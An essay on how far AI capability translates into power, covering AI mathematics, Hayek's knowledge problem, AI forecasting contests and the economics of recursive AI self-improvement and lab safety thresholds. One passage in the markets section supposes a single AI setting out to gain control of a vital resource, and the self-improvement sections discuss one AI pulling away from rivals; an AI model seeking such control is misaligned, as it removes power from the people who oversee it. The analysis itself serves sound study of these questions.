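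People also made Lean, the software that checks the proofs. Mathematicians have collected definitions and proved theorems in its shared library, Mathlib. Because Mathlib already defined the zeta function, the model needed only nine lines to state its result about the zeros. AI models now write much of the new code, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warn against letting them do it in a hurry. They expect great benefits from a well-coordinated effort to put all of mathematics into Lean, and lasting damage from a careless one.

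The model seems to have found most of its proofs alone, but it is hard to be sure because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The model may not need mathematicians' future work, even though their past work was essential to it. If they all stopped work tomorrow, it could still prove theorems from the existing literature, which it has already learned from, and check them with existing software. But it could not continue for long without electricity and working chips, which other people have to keep supplying.

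### Sciences that need experiments

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its questions are exact, its knowledge is mostly in writing, and its answers are easy to check. The same is true of theoretical computer science, where the October release did about as well. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in that field, including a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers.

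However, a faster algorithm can save very little time in practice. The usual method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. The model lowered this to about *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, which saves less than one step in a trillion even for a trillion measurements. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas. A model can therefore be far better than mathematicians at proving theorems and still gain almost no power over the physical world.

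AI companies hope that the ability to prove theorems will lead to more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Something like this is plausible for the parts of science that consist of thinking. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, for tasks such as summarising technical papers and debugging code. These uses save researchers time, but researchers still have to run the experiments.

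Experiments also take skills that are hard to put in writing. The mathematician Antonio Auffinger has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists and other scientists. In *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), he writes that biologists' intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft". A model that learns from papers will pick up less of that intuition than it will of mathematics.

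The greatest difference is in the consequences of failure. In October the model failed on more than 3,600 problems, which wasted only computing time. Suppose it had instead proposed 4,000 new drugs, of which the same number, 372, worked, and that testing each drug took 100 volunteers and a year. Finding the 372 would take 400,000 volunteers. A better model could avoid many of the failures, but even if it proposed only the 372 drugs that worked, showing that they worked would still take 37,200 volunteers and a year.

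## Markets: knowledge spread across millions of people

Shopkeepers, farmers and shipping agents, unlike mathematicians, write down very little of what they know, and much of it is out of date within a week. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy works mainly by putting such knowledge to use, and that no single mind could collect it. If he is right, a single AI, however fast it thinks, lacks knowledge that the rest of the economy has.

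### The price of tin

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts needed to plan an economy exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of knowledge in the heads of separate people. If a planner knew what everybody wants, what resources exist and what people can make from them, finding the best use of the resources would be purely a matter of logic.

Hayek accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Others know about an idle machine, or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. They can use this knowledge only if they make the decisions themselves or cooperate with whoever does.

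Prices coordinate these separate decisions. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Some users switch to a substitute, whose price then rises, so its users economise too. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although nobody ordered them to and hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network that lets each producer watch just a few dials.

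A four-digit price carries at most about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3), as much as a third of a second of speech. Hayek admired this brevity, but it leaves out details that some buyers need. A cannery deciding whether to rebuild its machines for aluminium needs to know whether a closed tin mine will reopen next month or stay shut for ten years, and today's tin price doesn't show which. Prices for later delivery help, but few markets offer them ten years ahead.

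### Could a planner do the calculation?

Hayek was joining an older dispute. Ludwig von Mises had argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that planners could not work out sensible uses for resources without market prices. Oskar Lange replied that a Central Pricing Board could set prices itself, and WordDisk's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* describes Hayek's article as a rebuttal to Lange. A planner has to collect the figures and then do an enormous calculation with them, and computing power helps far more with the calculation than with collecting the figures.

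Suppose a planner has one equation for each of ten million products, relating the amount produced to the amounts that other industries and consumers use. The textbook method for solving *n* equations takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, or 7 × 10^20 here, which a thousand H100 chips at full speed could do in about eleven minutes. But location matters too, because tin in Bolivia is not much use to a factory in Poland that needs it today. If the planner distinguishes 10,000 places, there are 10^11 equations, and the textbook method would take all the world's AI chips about 400 years.

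The equations can be solved much faster because most products depend directly on only a few others. A computer can start with a guess and improve it in repeated passes. If each equation involves a hundred quantities, each pass takes about 2 × 10^13 operations. One H100 at full speed could do that many in a fiftieth of a second, although the numbers would fill the memory of many chips. Real plans are harder because the future is uncertain and some goods, such as ships, can only be built in whole units, but faster computers and better methods reduce these difficulties.

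Calculation alone cannot reveal that a machine in Leeds is idle this afternoon. Hayek thought that official statistics could not supply such information either, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and these differences may be what matters. He concluded that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

AI may weaken this part of the argument too. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI can put into words or code what local workers know but have never written down, and can process far more information centrally. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb writes that a company's headquarters can then use local knowledge without leaving the decision to local people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore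 predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this.

The argument seems right about statistics, because a shop manager can describe a broken freezer to an AI in one sentence, and the AI can take in a million such sentences without averaging them. But people have to be willing to share what they know. Hayek's shipper makes money because others don't know about the half-empty ship, and so has good reason not to tell them.

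### Information that does not exist yet

Nobody knows how many people will pay £6 for a new kind of sandwich until somebody tries to sell it. Even the customers don't know, because they have never had to decide. Their choices create the information, so a planner cannot collect it beforehand even if everyone is honest and willing to help.

In a Project Syndicate column reprinted in Addis Fortune's *View From Arada* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu reads Hayek as mainly concerned with how people adapt to change, which creates information as well as using it. He infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with this kind of knowledge. You On AI's *Friedrich Hayek* states that planners who abolished the market would also abolish the process that produces the information they need.

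The objection is a good one against an AI that tries to replace the market, but much weaker against one that takes part in it. Prices are mostly public. An AI can read them as easily as a cannery can, combine them with whatever else it knows, and sell sandwiches to find out what people will pay. It can also predict many choices before people make them, and the better its predictions are, the fewer experiments it needs.

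### How to score a forecast

Forecasting contests can compare AI with pooled human judgement fairly directly. One way to pool judgements is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay 100 cents if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, a price of 60 cents implies a 60 per cent chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 70 per cent expects to gain 10 cents a share by buying, and buying pushes the price up. The market therefore rewards people for contributing what they know.

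The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

(p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. If the true chance is *q*, the average score is

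(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when they state the true chance, so the rule rewards honesty. The second term is due to luck alone, so on a question with a true chance of 70 per cent, nobody can average better than 0.21, however intelligent they are.

AI models forecast poorly when they have only the text of the question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without prices or web search. On the roughly 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Giving every question the same average probability would have scored 0.216. Some of the newer models' training data ran past June 2025, so it may have included some of the answers. But the test excluded today's best models, and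 a person who could look nothing up might not have done much better.

A fair test also has to give both sides the same information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that a market's final price reflects news right up to the result, while a model without web access has no information from after its training ended. Web access can give a model too much information when researchers use old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched people, partly because search engines sometimes misdate articles, which can reveal the answer. The best tests therefore use questions whose answers are not yet known.

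### When forecasters can see the price

ForecastBench is a test of this kind. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, and a computer generates the other half from data such as share prices and conflict records. The human benchmark is a group of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In late 2025 they still led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

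It took less time than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, was also the first to rank above them on market questions. Those questions are often about one-off events, and forecasting these takes more judgement than looking up data.

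But everyone, including the superforecasters, had seen the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. The table uses the Brier Index, which converts the score to a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent earns about 50. The figures are for market questions as of 11 August 2026.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
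|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models, which lack the tools that contestants can use, got nearly all their accuracy from the market price and would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market without that correction. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for those two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

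So one AI system has probably beaten the market price slightly, by about as much as the superforecasters did. But there is little data on the superforecasters, who made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have been settled, while some AI entries have answered thousands of later ones.

Two businesses doubt that most AI forecasts add much information to market prices. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that leading models add close to nothing, whereas superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round available. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives an example from 2023. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, traders shifted towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their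 forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, and one episode proves little, but an AI that relies on market prices does risk repeating traders' mistakes, as it would have in this case.

### When the human forecasts are secret

The forecasting site Metaculus holds tournaments in which AI programs cannot see the forecasts of its professional forecasters, or Pros. The programs can search the web, so they may find related prices elsewhere. In the tournament from January to April 2026, 173 programs answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the top ten programs' forecasts into one team forecast and the Pros' forecasts into another.

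The AI team scored −1.25 against the Pros, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Zero would be a tie. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means roughly that the programs gave the actual outcome a probability of 57 per cent when the Pros gave it 70. The 95 per cent interval for the new score, −4.87 to 2.37, includes zero, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had almost closed. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the AI team scored −0.26 in the summer tournament, a gap far too small to tell the teams apart.

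But the AI team was also a group of programs. The best program in the spring tournament scored −4.51 on its own against the Pros' team, and in the summer four of the ten Pros beat every individual program. Combining more programs did not always help. The combined forecast of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, because the weaker programs pulled it away from the better programs' forecasts.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and programs compete individually on about fifty questions. In spring, people took the first two places and a program from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a program was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

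### What equal forecasts leave open

AI forecasters may keep improving until they are well ahead of people, or both may be close to the limit set by luck. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect the limit to be close. The essayist Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think that the *q*(1 − *q*) term in the formula above already makes up most of the best forecasters' scores. Alexander has found no decisive answer to this, and expects the question to be settled in the next two years. Even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, AI would not necessarily be stuck at the human level in other work, since mathematical proofs, for example, involve no such luck.

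AI can also look for mistaken prices in far more markets than a person has time to study, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that, partly by doing this, his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had used up the easy opportunities and rivals with similar programs had arrived.

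Profits of this kind fit an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, which *ForesightFlow* (2026) summarises. If prices already contained all information, nobody could profit from gathering more, so nobody would pay to gather it. Some mispricing therefore has to remain. But each time the AI trades on a mispricing, it moves the price closer to the correct one, and everyone else can see the new price for free, even though the AI keeps its method secret.

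A planner also needs to forecast what would happen if someone built the factory here or closed the mine, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. Forecasts about AI have also gone badly. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium problems that year, but by late September AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem.

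The contests don't show that AI has overcome Hayek's problem, because their questions are about elections, wars and interest rates, on which journalists publish a great deal. No public market covers local details such as which of a city's delivery vans will be half empty on Thursday.

### Are markets already superintelligent?

In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, the economist Brad DeLong describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as "slow-AI" systems, which use rules to process information and coordinate millions of people. He writes that markets at their best can rival the most advanced methods of optimisation. This is partly right, since shops rarely run out of pencils even though nobody is in charge of supplying them.

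Markets optimise for something fairly narrow. Say a baker would give up 3 kilograms of sugar for a kilogram of butter, and the café next door would give up a kilogram of butter for 2 of sugar. Both gain by trading. In an ideal market, people keep making such trades until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That can happen however unequally the butter and sugar were divided to begin with. If rich people will pay more for a baldness cure than poor people can pay for a malaria drug, companies have more reason to work on baldness.

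Markets can also be inefficient. A factory that pollutes a river doesn't pay for the fish that die downstream, so its prices are too low. A monopolist produces too little in order to charge more. Sellers can hide a product's faults from buyers. DeLong stresses that markets can produce results that are socially catastrophic and efficient only in the narrowest sense.

These failures don't show that markets are unintelligent, since any mind can have bad aims or make mistakes. A more important difference is that a market has no goals of its own, but helps the people in it achieve theirs. A government that wants to land someone on the Moon can't instruct the market to do it. It sets up an organisation with that goal, and the organisation buys what it needs from the market. If a single AI set out to gain control of a vital resource, traders would sell to it as long as it paid enough.

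Critics also argue that markets combine knowledge much less well than is possible. Fifteen housecats together have about as many synapses as one person. If the cats could trade treats, the best hunter might specialise in hunting and all of them might eat better, but they would not learn algebra. A person can learn it because the synapses are all in one brain, where they can exchange much more information than trades convey. Similarly, an AI's copies could send each other everything they know about a mine closure, not just the resulting higher price of tin. The comparison is loose, because people in markets also talk, write and read. Even so, there is no obvious reason to expect a system that evolved from barter to be close to the best possible way to combine knowledge.

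### The Goodhart singularity

Hayek's argument has a newer version that applies to self-improvement. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a fully automated AI laboratory, cut off from the economy, could not produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The argument runs as follows:

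1. People and AIs get good at most tasks only through practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have writing about the task but no record of the steps by which anyone did it.
3. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist.
4. Simulations cannot fill the gap, because the AI has no way to check them and because some of the data depend on choices that people have yet to make.
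5. Therefore AI can become superhuman at most tasks only through use in the real world.

An isolated AI would improve its scores on the tests it had and wrongly treat this as general progress. On one widely used programming test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Reed compares training on descriptions to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. He also describes preparing for weeks to play Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and seeing his plans fail in the first few minutes.

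The successes in Go and mathematics fit this argument, since in both fields the computer could check its own results. Programming is a partial exception, because the code itself is the record of the work and AI companies use their own products. Forecasting fits less well, because every settled question provides a real-world result without anyone having to deploy an AI. History therefore contains more practice material than premise 2 suggests.

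The argument also shows only that an AI needs contact with the world, not how much it needs. A person who opens a café learns a lot in the first week. A million copies of an AI could each try something different in that week and share the results. Reed replies that nobody can develop an AI that learns this fast without testing it on varied real problems. This seems the weakest step, because the test problems only need to be new to the AI, and games, mathematics and old records supply plenty of new problems.

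Even if all five steps are right, they may favour a single AI over its rivals. Reed accepts that wide use could lead to superintelligence, and thinks AI companies may take over one industry after another to get the data. A successful model already deals with far more varied work than any ordinary firm. Each week, 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. If one in a hundred of them reported whether its advice had worked, OpenAI would receive 13,000 results a week. No consultancy has ever had so many clients, and a consultancy's staff could not all learn from each one.

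Many of these signals are poor, however. A lawyer who drafts a contract with AI seldom comes back three years later to say whether it held up in court, and running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten that wait. Many customers also forbid AI companies to train on their data, and Reed thinks the owners of this data have more bargaining power than they realise.

Customers may find it hard to act together to withhold their records from the AI. Each customer's records add only a little to what the AI can do, so each customer has good reason to share them in return for a better service, even if the AI later competes with all of them.

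## AI laboratories: how strong is the self-improvement loop?

AI companies can improve their models without waiting for customers' data. Their researchers already use each model to help build the next one, and if models come to do all the research, progress could speed up without outside help. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Two earlier loops of this kind suggest the contribution can be very small.

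### Engelbart and Intel

In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better tools. *Friendly Teams*, which Hanson wrote in 2008 during his debate with Yudkowsky, describes how far ahead Engelbart's team was. The team pioneered graphical interfaces and networked computers, and in 1968 it introduced the public to the mouse, videoconferencing, email and an early form of the web. Hanson asked whether the rest of the world should have worried that the team would displace it, as farmers once displaced hunters. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

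Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. An effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

Yudkowsky gives a different reason in *Engelbart*. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences, and Engelbart's tools could not help with that. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. His team also made only a small part of the progress it relied on. If a company makes 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, a 50 per cent boost to its own research speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent.

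In a passage Vinding quotes, Naam gives the example of Intel, where faster chips let engineers run more detailed simulations and leave more of the design work to software, which helps them make faster chips. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger, as happened at most large technology companies.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky tested the strength of Intel's loop by imagining its engineers working with computers from 1998, or with sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that chips would take 19 months to double in power with the old computers and 17 with the new ones, instead of the usual 18, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together and would hardly notice the cost.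 He had never worked at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected, but the loop was weak even if his guesses were off by several months.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. Since 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36, the chips would become infinitely fast after three years. Yudkowsky knew that this was physically impossible and did not offer it as a forecast. Hanson complained that the model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include. But it shows how much the pace of progress depends on whether the researchers merely use the product or run on it. AI laboratories are somewhere in between, because people and models now both do the research.

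### When progress speeds up

Economists describe the loop with a simple model. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once S has doubled.

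As long as people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to offset the rising difficulty. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling S lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), and growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles.

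The table shows three cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

The value of r also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind and learns nothing from the leader. After the leader's first doubling, its software is twice as efficient as the rival's. After the tenth, it is eight times as efficient if r is 1.2, but only about 10 per cent more efficient if r is 0.7. A single AI could therefore pull away from close rivals if r stayed above 1 and its developer kept its discoveries secret, but if r is below 1, the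 rivals catch up even without spying.

With r at 1.2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in just under four years, which again can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than such models suggest, and describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. It also stresses the time each trip round the loop takes. The model above assumes that every improvement helps with research immediately, but a laboratory may need months to train and test a new AI model.

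Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how the time between model generations limits the speed of self-improvement. Suppose that each small extra improvement leads to two more of the same size in the next generation. The effect of the first improvement then at most doubles with each generation, however fast the research is. If a generation takes six months, the effect grows at most fourfold a year. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the time between generations.

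### Estimates of r

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate r this way in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They take an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which means software efficiency triples. The staff of leading AI companies and the computing power available for experiments have also grown about threefold a year. That gives an r of about 1, which is on the dividing line.

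But the figure for software is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all improvements together. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 (ln 1.5 / ln 3) and 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3).

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, are more optimistic. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they argue that evidence from past research suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. The best data come from image recognition, for which Epoch AI estimated an r of about 1.4. In a later report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjust for several differences between past research and a fully automated laboratory, and reach a central estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.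 They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

These estimates don't show whether the true value of r is above or below 1. They also come from a period when people did the research and the number of chips rose every year. Software may have improved partly because researchers had more chips to experiment with. If so, an r calculated from staff numbers alone would be too high for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

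### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers learn by training models and seeing how well they work. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips for their experiments, most might spend their time waiting.

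How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is the number of researchers and E is the computing power for experiments, a standard formula for research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × E). A σ of 0 means the two inputs can't replace each other at all, like left and right shoes. The next table shows how research effort changes when the number of researchers rises and the computing power for experiments stays the same.

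| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the research | 2 times the research |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments limits how much research can be done, however many AI researchers there are. At a σ of 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double research output.

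The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of staff and chips changed as the cost of each changed. When they counted all the computing power used for research, σ came out at about 2.6, so researchers could easily make up for a lack of chips. They then counted the number of experiments that computing power could run at the size of a leading model. This number grew much more slowly, because leading models kept getting bigger, and by this measure σ was about zero.

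The same data support two very different answers, so the question remains open. The right measure depends on whether a small experiment shows what will work in a large model. It often does, and companies routinely extrapolate from small training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and others that many improvements to AI software help most at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless without enough computing power to benefit from it, so an automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would accumulate good ideas that it couldn't use.

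An episode at OpenAI suggests that experiments already compete for chips. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because of early evidence that it had dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the part of the company's research it analysed, the number of chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent over the following week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

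More intelligent researchers could still get more out of each experiment. They might choose better experiments, stop bad ones early, or notice a bug before it ruins a week's run. These gains could be large, but they are another form of the substitution that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, and nobody knows its limits yet.

### What the companies measure

AI models now write most of the code at leading AI companies, but that doesn't mean they do most of the research. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares automating half the tasks in AI research to doubling the staff, because people can move to the tasks that remain. It also argues that easy coding tasks can't have been holding up progress much, since companies could have hired more junior programmers to do them.

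OpenAI published an account of its own research in September 2026. Before June, its AI agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

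An agent's day is probably worth much less than a person's. If the two were worth the same, research effort would be about four times what people alone provide. But people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what the agents write. The agents also need a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

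Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, after agents became good at solving such problems, and one team stopped holding office hours so that it could work on other improvements. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had far more chips than a year earlier. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as figures like these, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

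Cunningham and colleagues collect similar figures from Anthropic. Each engineer there added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, while models released in 2025 had only matched the researchers. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times.

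People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, though. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. The models have improved greatly since then, so AI probably saves time now, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating how much.

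The companies also have thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three models it covered reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one sign of the next level, "Critical", is that progress from one generation of models to the next has been five times as fast as before for several months. Seven months at that speed would produce about three years of ordinary progress, so this sign would appear very late. Another criticism in the post is that OpenAI doesn't define a generation and judges for itself whether it has reached the threshold. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress.

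OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share some of this concern. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, on the same weekend as OpenAI's account, he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a single test. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort makes the software better. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output changes when its input rises by 1 per cent. In their test, the strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If it is above 1, progress speeds up without more staff or chips.

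The last step is r. In the simple model above, AI did all the research and the other two steps multiplied to 1, so only r mattered. When AI does only part of the research, the loop can fade even if r is above 1. For example, if r is 1.2 but a 1 per cent improvement in software adds only 0.5 per cent to research effort, the strength of the loop is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so it fades.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many tests of AI models into one scale. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

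The actual increase has been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If Opus 4.8 now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimated, the gain is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, and the strength of the loop is 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure is twofold, the strength is 0.28.

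However, 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the later points probably raised productivity much more than the earlier ones. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first eight points and then reached four times its starting level over the last eight, the recent gain would be 13 per cent per point and the loop's strength would be 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon become self-sustaining. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months, which fits this trend.

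They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. A model could become far better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving only slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. A laboratory could then have a software explosion but gain little power over anything else, at least until the improvements spread to other abilities.

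A narrow explosion might also end quickly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts", and think AI is likely to cause them because it will be better at improving some parts of the software than others.

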